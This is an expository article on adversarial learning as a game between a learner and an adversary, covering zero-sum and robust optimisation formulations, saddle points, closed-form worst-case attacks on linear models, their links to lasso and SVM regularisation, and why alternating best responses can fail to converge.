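# Adversarial learning as a game: zero-sum and robust optimisation formulations, and when they can be solved

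## The learner, the adversary and what it means to solve their game

Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models whose inputs an opponent will change. The usual example is a spam filter. An email provider trains the filter on old messages, and when spammers notice that their messages are blocked, they rewrite them until they get through. Similarly, malware authors scramble their code to get past virus scanners, and researchers alter photographs with noise too faint for a person to see, which changes an image classifier's answer. Most learning theory assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. That assumption fails here because the opponent changes the data in response to the model.

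The learner and the adversary react to each other, so it is natural to describe their interaction as a game. The *learner* chooses the model's parameters and wants to keep its losses low. The *adversary* changes the data that the model will see. The mathematics predates this application. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about two-player games in 1928, and in the 1940s Abraham Wald recast statistical decisions as a game against nature. The game can be written down in a few lines, but solving it is harder, partly because "solving" can mean several things, and a game that is easy to solve in one sense may be intractable in another.

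### Two players, two cost functions

A two-class classifier is trained on examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$, a list of numbers such as word counts or pixel values, and a label $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The model computes a score $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters, and predicts the sign of the score. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, while a deep network computes it through many layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions between them. The prediction is right when $y f_\theta(x)$ is positive.

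A loss measures the quality of a prediction as a number. The obvious choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, which is also what people ultimately care about. But learners usually train by gradient descent, which computes the gradient (the rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes) and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The number of mistakes is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and gives no direction to move in. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the game on raw errors can't be implemented with gradient-based methods.

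In practice, a continuous *surrogate loss* replaces the count. Cevher's *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial Machine Learning* lists the common ones, including the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f_\theta(x))$, and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f_\theta(x)})$. Both fall as the score moves further onto the correct side, and the hinge loss reaches zero once $y f_\theta(x)$ is at least 1.

The adversary acts after training. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2016) call this evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. They also assume that the adversary's changes do not alter the true labels, which is reasonable enough for their examples because spam with a disguised subject line is still spam.

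Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, gave each player its own cost function. Write $\tilde x_i$ for the changed version of $x_i$, and $\tilde x$ for all the changed inputs together. In slightly altered notation, the learner pays $C_L$ and the adversary pays $C_A$:

$$C_L(\theta,\tilde x)=\sum_{i} a_i\,\ell_L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_L\,\Omega_L(\theta)$$

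$$C_A(\theta,\tilde x)=\sum_{i} b_i\,\ell_A\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_A\,\Omega_A(x,\tilde x)$$

The weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ let some examples matter more than others, as when an email provider would rather let through ten pieces of spam than lose one business letter. The penalty $\Omega_L$ discourages extreme parameters. The term $\Omega_A$ penalises the adversary for changing the data, since a spammer gains nothing from an advertisement too garbled to read. The numbers $\rho_L$ and $\rho_A$ set the strength of these penalties. The altered copy of the training sample, $\tilde x$, stands in for future data, which neither player has yet.

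Each player's cost depends on both players' moves, so neither has a best move independent of the other's, and solving the game requires an assumption about what each player knows. If both move at once, the standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair $(\theta^*,\tilde x^*)$ from which neither player can lower its own cost by changing only its own move. There may be no such pair, or there may be several. Brückner and colleagues warn that if there are several and the players aim for different ones, the resulting pair of moves can be arbitrarily bad for both.

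If one player commits first and the other replies after seeing the commitment, the game is a *Stackelberg game*. One solves it backwards, by first working out the adversary's best replies to every $\theta$ and then choosing the $\theta$ for which those replies give the learner the lowest loss. If the adversary has several equally good replies, the learner in *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) assumes the one that is worst for the learner. Which order of play is right depends on the application. Brückner and colleagues regard the Stackelberg version as a pessimistic approximation for spam and card fraud, because providers do not publish full documentation of their defences.

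### From the general game to robust optimisation

Robust optimisation developed separately from machine learning. In *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, Pokutta and Xu (2017) describe it as the search for a decision that does well against the worst data in some uncertainty set, when no probability distribution is available. Training a classifier against an adversary can take exactly this form, but deriving it from the two cost functions above requires four assumptions.

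If $\ell_A=-\ell_L$ and $b_i=a_i$, the adversary gains whatever the learner loses on each example. A game in which this holds for the whole cost is a *zero-sum game*. Brückner works through the case of opposite losses and notes that the game is strictly zero-sum only when both penalty weights are 0. The learner's penalty does not depend on the adversary's move, so subtracting it from the adversary's cost does not change the adversary's choices. The adversary's penalty is harder to handle and stays in the game for now.

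The assumption that the learner and the adversary have opposite interests is often unrealistic. A fraudster wants profit, while an email provider wants to catch spam without losing real mail, and these goals are not exact opposites. Brückner and colleagues call the worst-case assumption overly pessimistic for such games. Minimising the worst case still gives the learner an upper bound on its loss over the given examples, and this bound holds whatever the adversary's goal, as long as the adversary makes only the permitted changes.

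Now suppose the adversary moves second, after fully observing $\theta$. In a general Stackelberg game, this produces a two-level problem in which the learner optimises its own objective subject to the adversary optimising a different one. With opposite losses and no penalties, both levels share the same objective, and the learner minimises over $\theta$ the maximum that the adversary attains over $\tilde x$. Ties between the adversary's best replies do not matter, because they all give the learner the same loss.

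The third assumption confines each input to its own *perturbation set* $\Delta(x_i)$. This is often a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in some norm, which measures the size of a change (for instance, by the largest change to any one pixel or by straight-line distance). Because the sets are separate, changing one input doesn't limit how the adversary can change another, so the maximum of the average loss equals the average of the maximum losses. An attack on the whole data set can therefore be split into $n$ attacks on single inputs. Pokutta and Xu write the maximum outside the sum and Brückner splits it into $n$ separate problems, but the value is the same. This split would not be possible if the adversary faced a single limit on the total change across the data set.

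The last step is to set $\Omega_A$ to zero for permitted changes and infinity for all others, which removes the penalty left over from the zero-sum step. Brückner instead starts with a soft penalty, proportional to the squared distance between $\tilde x_i$ and $x_i$, and then replaces it with a hard limit. One direction of this replacement is easy to check. Suppose $\tilde x_i$ maximises the loss minus the penalty and lies at distance $r$ from $x_i$. No point within distance $r$ has a greater penalty, so any such point with a higher loss would have been a better choice. Therefore $\tilde x_i$ also solves the hard-limit problem with radius $r$. But $r$ depends on the model and the example, so using one fixed $\varepsilon$ for all of them is a modelling assumption that does not follow algebraically from the soft version.

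With equal weights, and with the learner's penalty left out, the four assumptions give

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\tilde x_i\in\Delta(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),y_i\big).$$

The learner minimises the *robust risk*, which is the average loss when every input has been changed in the worst permitted way. The maximisation for a fixed model is the *inner problem*, and the minimisation over $\theta$ is the *outer problem*. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) describes this formulation, with the count of errors as the loss, as the starting point for many algorithms designed for robustness. In a closely related version, the adversary responds with a probability distribution instead of a change to each input. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats that version as a zero-sum game with the same order of play.

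### Why a min-max is not yet a saddle point

Once the adversary has maximised over $\tilde x$, the result depends only on $\theta$. Cevher shows this by putting a brace under the inner maximum and labelling it as a single function for the learner to minimise. The adversary's maximisation is part of that function's definition, so robust optimisation is one optimisation problem even though two players appear in the formula.

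A minimum usually exists, too. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) shows that the game for deep networks has a Stackelberg equilibrium when the objective is continuous and both players' sets of moves are compact. For finite lists of numbers, compact means closed and bounded.

A *saddle point* asks for more. Writing $L(\theta,\tilde x)$ for the average loss, it is a pair with

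$$L(\theta^*,\tilde x)\ \le\ L(\theta^*,\tilde x^*)\ \le\ L(\theta,\tilde x^*)\quad\text{for all permitted }\theta\text{ and }\tilde x.$$

In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game. A solution of the min-max problem, together with the worst attack on it, always satisfies the left inequality but may violate the right one. The learner chose $\theta^*$ because it does best against an adversary who would adapt to any alternative. If the attack stayed fixed at $\tilde x^*$, some other $\theta$ might do better against it.

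How far apart the two notions are depends on how much it is worth to move second. For every pair $(\theta,\tilde x)$,

$$\min_{\theta'}L(\theta',\tilde x)\ \le\ L(\theta,\tilde x)\ \le\ \max_{\tilde x'}L(\theta,\tilde x').$$

The left end does not involve $\theta$ and the right end does not involve $\tilde x$. So the largest possible left end is still no larger than the smallest possible right end:

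$$\max_{\tilde x}\min_{\theta}L(\theta,\tilde x)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\max_{\tilde x}L(\theta,\tilde x).$$

The learner replies to the adversary on the left side, and the adversary replies to the learner on the right. The inequality holds for any $L$ whose minima and maxima exist, because seeing the opponent's move never hurts. When the two sides are equal, a saddle point exists and the order of play does not matter.

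They need not be equal, as an example with two filters shows. Filter A checks the text of a message, and filter B checks the sender's address. The spammer has time either to forge the address or to rewrite the text, but not both. The learner's loss is 1 if the message gets through.

| | Spammer forges the address | Spammer rewrites the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A (reads the text) | 0 | 1 |
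| Filter B (checks the address) | 1 | 0 |

If the spammer moves second, it sees the filter and picks the trick that gets past it, so the min-max value is 1. If the learner moves second, it picks the filter that catches the trick, so the max-min value is 0. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because the spammer would gain by switching tricks wherever the loss is 0, and the learner would gain by switching filters wherever it is 1.

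The players can also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over a player's moves. If the learner uses filter A with probability $p$, its expected loss is $1-p$ against a forged address and $p$ against a rewritten text. The larger of the two is smallest at $p=1/2$, where both equal 1/2. If the spammer uses each trick half the time, the learner's expected loss is also 1/2, whichever filter it uses. So the game has a saddle point in mixed strategies, with value 1/2, midway between the two pure values.

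Flipping a coin to choose the filter cuts the learner's loss from 1 to 1/2 only if the spammer cannot see the result. If the spammer learns which filter is running today, the loss is 1 again. Pokutta and Xu distinguish adversaries who can anticipate the current random draw from those who cannot, and show that some published methods for robust optimisation fail because they confuse the two. When the draw stays hidden, randomising hedges against the failure of any single choice. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) adds that the randomised version of a robust problem is often much easier to solve, which is another reason to study classifiers that randomise.

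The minimax theorem explains why mixing closes the gap, and it relies on convexity. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl-shaped curve, and concave if the segment never runs above it. In a common form of the theorem, max-min equals min-max and a saddle point exists if both players' sets of moves are compact and convex, and $L$ is continuous, convex in $\theta$ for each fixed $\tilde x$, and concave in $\tilde x$ for each fixed $\theta$.

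The two filters fail the first condition because a set of two options contains nothing between them. Mixing fixes this, since the probability $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1. The expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, and therefore both convex and concave in each. The same argument covers every table with finitely many rows and columns, which was von Neumann's original case.

For classifiers with real-valued parameters, the conditions are much harder to meet, especially when the game is zero-sum. Brückner and colleagues prove that their general game has an equilibrium when both players' losses and penalties are convex and their sets of moves are compact and convex. But Brückner observes that if $\ell_A=-\ell_L$, the two losses cannot both be convex, except in the trivial case where they are linear. Rota Bulò and colleagues use a weaker property, quasi-convexity, which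 allows a loss curve to flatten out but not to form a second valley, but deep networks have neither property.

Randomising also helps here, at least in theory. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy* applies a theorem of Irving Glicksberg, which needs only compact sets and a continuous objective, to conclude that the simultaneous game on deep networks has a mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium may be a probability distribution over an infinite family of networks, and the theorem gives no way to find it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when players are limited to a convenient family of distributions, a restriction that Rota Bulò and colleagues impose to make computation possible.

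### Three meanings of "solve"

Someone who claims to have solved an adversarial learning problem could mean the inner problem, the outer problem or the equilibrium.

The first question is whether the learner can solve the inner problem exactly, that is, compute the worst permitted change for a fixed model and input. Everything else depends on this. An exact solution gives the global maximum of the loss, either from a formula or to any desired accuracy. An attack found by trial and error or gradient ascent is also a permitted change, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum and may fall below it. A learner who relies on such attacks may therefore underestimate the robust risk, and cannot tell by how much without further work. Guaranteeing that no permitted change will flip a decision requires an upper bound on the maximum loss.

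If the learner can solve the inner problem, the obvious way to look for the parameters with the lowest robust risk overall is again gradient descent. Brückner notes that this works when the inner maximum has a unique solution for every $\theta$, though the inner problem must be solved again at each step. Whether the descent reaches the lowest robust risk depends on convexity, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum.

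Cevher tabulates the standard rates for smooth functions. For convex ones with exact gradients, the gap to the lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps, so ten times the accuracy costs roughly ten times the steps. With gradients estimated from random samples the rate drops to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and ten times the accuracy costs a hundred times the steps. For nonconvex functions the guarantee changes in kind. The gradient becomes small, and that is all. The learner may have stopped in a shallow valley far above the best one. (With two players and no convexity even this weaker aim becomes doubtful, as complexity results for smooth min-max problems have made clear.)

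The remaining question is whether the game has an equilibrium, in pure or mixed strategies. This matters if the learner does not commit first, or wants to know whether randomising would help. It matters less if the learner has to publish one fixed model, because the min-max solution is then the right target whether or not it is part of a saddle point.

Negative answers to the two computational questions are usually proofs that a problem is NP-hard. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, as opposed to $2^n$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence, though finding that evidence may take far longer. For example, an attacker who can alter or leave alone each of 100 words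 has $2^{100}$ combinations to consider, about $10^{30}$, but checking whether a given combination gets past the filter is quick.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But NP-hardness is about the worst instances, and good software can solve some large instances of many NP-hard problems in seconds.

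Brückner points out that two-level problems, such as general Stackelberg games, are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Opposite interests simplify the problem by removing the second objective, but the inner maximum can still be hard to compute. If evaluating the robust risk at one $\theta$ is NP-hard, a convex outer problem helps little. Nonconvexity alone does not prove that a problem is hard, because some nonconvex problems are easy. Pokutta and Xu call the exact solution of adversarial training intractable because the problem is not convex. That seems a fair description of the current situation for neural networks, but proving that a particular nonconvex problem is hard takes a separate argument.

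The three answers can differ for the same game. In the two-filter game, reading the table is enough to solve the inner and outer problems, but there is no pure equilibrium. For deep networks, a mixed equilibrium exists, but no known general method is guaranteed to reach the global minimum of the robust risk.

For linear models with the hinge loss, the outer problem is convex for any perturbation set. The loss is convex in $\theta$ for each fixed change to the inputs, and both taking the maximum over changes and averaging those maxima preserve convexity. In the inner problem, the adversary maximises a convex function, which is generally hard because such a function can have a separate local maximum at every corner of the set. In the linear case, however, the hinge loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum, so the adversary only has to push that sum as far as the perturbation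 set allows.

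## Linear models, where the worst attack has a formula

A linear model gives an input $x$ the score $f_\theta(x)=w^\top x+b$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. On an example with label $y$, the *margin* is $m=y(w^\top x+b)$. An adversary who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$. This change doesn't depend on $x$, so the adversary can work out the best $\delta$ from the weights and the label alone.

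Let the perturbation set be a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in some norm. The *dual norm* of the weights is their largest inner product with any vector of norm at most one:

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w^\top u.$$

Every permitted change is $\varepsilon$ times such a vector $u$, so no change can lower the margin by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The adversary achieves exactly this drop by taking the $u$ that maximises the inner product and adding $-y\varepsilon u$ to the input. If the loss $\ell$ never increases as the margin grows, the lowest margin gives the highest loss, and therefore

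$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(y(w^\top(x+\delta)+b)\big)=\ell\big(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The argument does not need a convex loss. It works for the hinge and logistic losses, and also for the plain count of errors.

| Limit on the change | Dual norm of the weights | Worst change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each entry moves by at most $\varepsilon$ (maximum norm) | Sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$ | Every entry moves by $\varepsilon$, against the sign of $y w_j$ |
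| Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ | Euclidean length, $\|w\|_2$ | A step of length $\varepsilon$ along $-y w$ |
| Absolute changes add up to at most $\varepsilon$ | Largest absolute weight, $\|w\|_\infty$ | The whole budget goes on one feature with the largest absolute weight |

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) derives such constructions from Hölder's inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of one vector's norm and the other's dual norm. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives one closed form that covers every norm. The worst change points along a subgradient of the dual norm, a generalised slope that exists even at the norm's corners.

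Suppose a linear model has weights $(2,-1)$ and no constant, and the input $(1,1)$ has label $+1$. The margin is $2-1=1$ and the hinge loss is 0. An adversary who can move each entry by up to 0.2 can reduce the margin by at most $0.2\times 3=0.6$, because the absolute weights add up to 3. To do this, the adversary lowers the first entry, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The input becomes $(0.8,\,1.2)$ and the margin $1.6-1.2=0.4$. The hinge loss rises to 0.6, and the logistic loss rises from about 0.31 to 0.51.

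The prediction is still right. The margin reaches zero only at a radius of 1/3, and for any smaller radius the formula gives a certificate, a proof that no permitted change to this input alters the decision. For a linear model, checking whether $m>\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ takes only one pass through the weights.

With many features, the choice of norm matters a great deal. Ribeiro and Schön describe a regression problem with $p$ features, each weakly related to the output $y$ (mean $y/\sqrt p$, variance $1/p$). A model that puts weight $1/\sqrt p$ on every feature averages out the noise, and its expected squared error is $1/p$. Its weights have Euclidean length 1, but their absolute values add up to $\sqrt p$, so under an attack of size $\varepsilon$ in the maximum norm the expected squared error is at least $\varepsilon^2 p$. As $p$ grows, this error grows without limit while the ordinary error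 goes to zero. Some of this comes from the scaling, because the features shrink as $p$ grows and $\varepsilon$ does not. With 10,000 features a typical entry is about 0.01, so an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can cancel it.

### The learner's problem becomes an ordinary minimisation

Once the worst attack has a formula, the learner can substitute it and forget about the inner problem. For the hinge and logistic losses the results are

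$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\ 1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big),$$

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big).$$

In regression, $y_i$ is a number to predict and the usual loss is the squared error, which punishes misses in both directions. The adversary can move the prediction up or down by as much as $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and it pushes away from the target. The absolute residual therefore grows by exactly that amount:

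$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|y_i-w^\top x_i-b|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

If the target in the example above were 1.5, the residual would go from 0.5 to 1.1 and the squared loss from 0.25 to 1.21.

The argument for the hinge loss also applies to the other two losses, so all three problems are convex. With the hinge loss and the maximum norm, the learner can write the problem as a linear programme, which means optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programmes have existed since 1979.

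Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a version for any convex loss of a linear score, subject to a mild continuity condition. For these losses, the worst case is always at one end of the interval over which the adversary can move the score. Maurya and colleagues instead keep the attack as a separate step. Their algorithm computes the worst change to each example from the closed form, takes one gradient step on the changed data and repeats. Their table of results lists no earlier solution for the hinge loss. This slightly understates earlier work, because the one-line argument above covers every decreasing loss, including the hinge.

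The closed form requires the loss to depend on the input only through a single linear score. For graphical models, which describe dependencies among variables, Maurya and colleagues need to solve a one-variable optimisation problem when the attack has a Euclidean limit, and a semidefinite programme (a convex problem over matrices) when the limit applies to each entry. They also claim to find a globally optimal attack on two-layer networks using a different method.

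### Almost regularisation

*Regularisation* usually means adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss, so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the sample. The robust problems also contain the norm of the weights, but inside the loss instead of added to it. Robustness is therefore not the same as regularisation in general, though people often say it is.

The hinge loss shows how a robust loss differs from an ordinary loss with a separate norm penalty. Adding a positive number $t$ inside the hinge raises the loss by at most $t$, so the robust hinge loss is never more than the ordinary hinge loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The two are equal on every example whose original margin is at most 1, but they differ on examples that lie far on the correct side. For example, with the weights $(2,-1)$, the attack lowers the margin of the input $(2,1)$ from 3 to 2.4. The robust loss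 stays at 0, whereas a separate penalty would still add 0.6.

An exact equivalence does exist, for a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. They showed that it is precisely equivalent to a robust problem. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes out both sides. In the notation used here, with $[z]_+=\max(0,z)$,

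$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-y_i(w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big]_+$$

has the same solutions as

$$\min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big]_+ .$$

The adversary has a single budget $c$ for the whole data set and may use all of it on one example. The equivalence also needs training data that no hyperplane separates. The proof is short and uses both conditions. Perturbing one example by an amount $t$ raises its hinge loss by at most $t\|w\|_*$, so the total loss rises by at most $c\|w\|_*$. If no hyperplane separates the data, every choice of $w$ and $b$ misclassifies some example. That example is already on the sloped part of the hinge loss, so the adversary can raise the loss by the full $c\|w\|_*$ by using the whole budget on it. The two objectives therefore agree for every $w$ and $b$.

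The equivalence can fail on separable data. Suppose a hyperplane separates the classes with a gap of more than $c$ on each side. The learner can then scale up the weights until every margin under attack is large enough to make the robust loss zero, while the penalised loss stays positive.

An SVM with penalty $c\|w\|_*$ is therefore robust against an adversary whose budget is pooled across all the examples. If each example has its own limit $\varepsilon$, as in standard robust optimisation, the adversary is weaker than one with a pooled budget of $n\varepsilon$, so the SVM with $c=n\varepsilon$ minimises an upper bound on the total robust loss. Xu and colleagues also use the equivalence to give a new proof that SVMs approach the best possible error as the data grow, and they present robustness as the reason regularised SVMs generalise well. Robustness is one reason, but older proofs reach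 similar conclusions without it.

Earlier work had used worst-case reasoning to train linear classifiers. In 2003, Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues did so for data in which each feature is known only to lie within an interval, which is the maximum-norm case with a separate radius for each feature. In 2006, Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis considered an adversary who deletes a fixed number of features from each input, as a spammer might drop a few telltale words. That perturbation set is not a ball, but because the classifier is linear, the adversary can still find the worst attack by ranking the features by how much each adds to the margin and deleting those at the top.

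For regression, too, the penalty depends on how the adversary's budget is divided. The inputs form a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) point out in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that limiting the change to each row separately gives adversarial training, whereas limiting the change to each column gives the square-root lasso. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) adds that a single limit on the change to the whole matrix gives a method related to ridge regression. In the table, $r$ is the vector of residuals on the unchanged data.

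| The adversary's limit | What the learner minimises |
| --- | --- |
| Each example changes by at most $\varepsilon$ | Average of $(\lvert r_i\rvert+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$ |
| Each feature's column changes by at most $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length | $\|r\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ |
| The whole matrix changes by at most $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length | $\|r\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ |

The norm moves outside the loss only when the adversary can pool changes across examples. Similar penalties arise when the adversary shifts the whole data distribution.

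### The lasso, and a sudden jump to interpolation

Even where the equivalence is not exact, the solutions can be close. The *lasso* adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the average squared error and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. *Ridge regression* adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ and shrinks all the weights smoothly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues compared these methods with adversarial training on records of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each. As they varied the radius, the weights from maximum-norm adversarial training traced almost the same curves as those of the lasso, including the zeros.

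Expanding the robust squared loss explains this. For one example it is

$$r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

The first and last terms look like ordinary regularised regression, and the middle term couples the penalty to the errors. Suppose the outputs are all non-negative, the features have mean zero, the model has no constant term and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then every residual is non-negative, and the average residual equals the average output for all such weights. The middle term is therefore a fixed multiple of $\|w\|_*$, and the solution coincides with a lasso solution for some penalty strength, though no formula gives that strength. Without these assumptions the match is approximate. Ribeiro and Schön show a cruder bound that always holds, with the expected robust loss between one and two times the sum of the ordinary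 expected loss and $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$.

The similarity ends when there are more weights than examples. Many different weight vectors then typically fit the training data perfectly, or *interpolate* it. Ridge regression only approaches the interpolating vector with the smallest Euclidean norm as its penalty shrinks towards zero, whereas adversarial training reaches it. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove that, if every possible set of outputs can be fitted perfectly by some weight vector, the interpolating vector with the smallest dual norm solves the robust problem if and only if the radius is at most some positive threshold.

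Their one-example case has a single input of Euclidean length 1 with target 1, and weights equal to $a$ times the input. The learner minimises the square of $|1-a|+\varepsilon|a|$. Between $a=0$ and $a=1$, the expression before squaring is the straight line $1-(1-\varepsilon)a$. If $\varepsilon<1$, the line slopes downwards and the best choice is $a=1$, a perfect fit. If $\varepsilon>1$, it slopes upwards and the best choice is $a=0$, which predicts 0 for every input. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda a^2$ would instead give $a=1/(1+\lambda)$, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as $\lambda$ grows.

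In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error abruptly dropped to zero at the predicted threshold. So training against a small attack does not stop the model from fitting noise, although it does select the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm. The robustness of that solution depends on whether the attack used in training and the attack it later faces are measured in the same norm. A solution with a small Euclidean norm can still have a large sum of absolute weights, which makes it very vulnerable to an attack in the maximum norm.

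The radius in maximum-norm adversarial training is easier to choose in practice than the penalty in the lasso. The lasso's theoretical guarantee needs a penalty proportional to the size of the noise in the outputs, which the learner rarely knows. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for maximum-norm adversarial training with a radius that does not depend on the noise level, because the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator of their formula and its scale cancels.

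### How fast can the learner solve it?

A general-purpose solver may be slow even on a convex problem. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) presents specialised methods for the squared and logistic losses.

For the squared loss they use an identity about sums of positive numbers:

$$\Big(\sum_t a_t\Big)^2=\min_{\eta}\ \sum_t \frac{a_t^2}{\eta_t},\qquad \eta_t>0,\quad \sum_t\eta_t=1.$$

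For $a=(1,3)$ the left side is 16, and the best $\eta$ is $(1/4,\,3/4)$, which gives $4+12$. The identity replaces the square of a sum of absolute values with a weighted sum of squares. The algorithm then alternates between a weighted ridge regression and an update of $\eta$, both of which have closed-form solutions.

The logistic loss is hard to minimise here because $\|w\|_*$ has corners, where gradient methods slow down. Replacing the norm with an extra variable, constrained to be at least as large as the norm up to a scaling, makes the objective smooth. A gradient method that projects back onto the constraint then has an error that shrinks like $1/k$ after $k$ steps, or $1/k^2$ with momentum. Gradient descent on the original problem only guarantees $1/\sqrt k$.

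They tested the regression solver on genetic data from 504 lines of wheat with 55,067 features. It finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a popular general-purpose package, had not converged after a day. Their other timings, in seconds, are less dramatic:

| Number of weights | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with MOSEK, a commercial solver | Specialised solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
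| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

All three solvers can handle the problem at 30,000 weights, but the specialised method is usefully faster, at about four times the speed of the default and a little over twice the speed of MOSEK.

The robust models also lost little accuracy on clean data. Maximum-norm adversarial training, with a default radius set by simulation, was compared with a lasso whose penalty was tuned by cross-validation, that is, by repeatedly holding out part of the data. On the abalone data set (predicting a shellfish's age from its measurements), the robust model explained 49% of the variance on clean test data and the lasso 52%. Under attack with radius 0.2, the robust model still explained 18%, while the lasso did worse than always predicting the average. The robust model did better under attack on all seven regression data sets, though on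 some by only a few percentage points.

### Why taking turns can fail

One way to train a robust linear model is to substitute the formula. Another is to let the players take turns: the adversary attacks the current model, the learner trains a new model on the attacked data, and the two steps repeat. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can continue forever without settling, even when both players find their best response every time.

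In their game, each feature $x_j$ has mean $y\mu_j$, so its means for the two classes differ only in sign, and the features are independent given the label. The learner minimises the expected hinge loss plus a squared penalty on the weights, and the adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Balcan and colleagues call a feature *non-robust* if $|\mu_j|\le\varepsilon$, meaning that the adversary can shift its mean to zero or past it.

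When $\mu_j=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and the current model gives feature $j$ a positive weight, the adversary shifts the feature's average for the positive class from 0.01 to $-0.01$. The learner trains on this data, where the feature points the other way, and gives it a negative weight. The adversary then pushes in the opposite direction, the average becomes 0.03, and the learner returns to a positive weight. Each reply is optimal only against the opponent's last move. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if enough features have $\varepsilon>2\mu_j$ and bounded variance, and the penalty is strong enough.

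The game nevertheless has a pure Nash equilibrium, and the learner's model is the same in every equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average zero for both classes, and shifts the robust features by the full $\varepsilon$. The non-robust features are then pure noise, which can't lower the expectation of a convex loss, so the learner gives them zero weight. The adversary therefore gains nothing by moving them any further. The usual minimax theorem does not apply, because the adversary maximises a convex function, but the theorem's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so an equilibrium can still exist.

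The learner can find the equilibrium model by solving the reduced problem, without simulating the game. Since a saddle point exists, its model must minimise the worst-case loss, and the squared penalty makes that minimiser unique. In the reduced problem, the attack changes with the weights during the minimisation. Each unit of weight on a non-robust feature raises the expected margin by at most $|\mu_j|$, but the attack lowers it by $\varepsilon$, so the best weight is zero.

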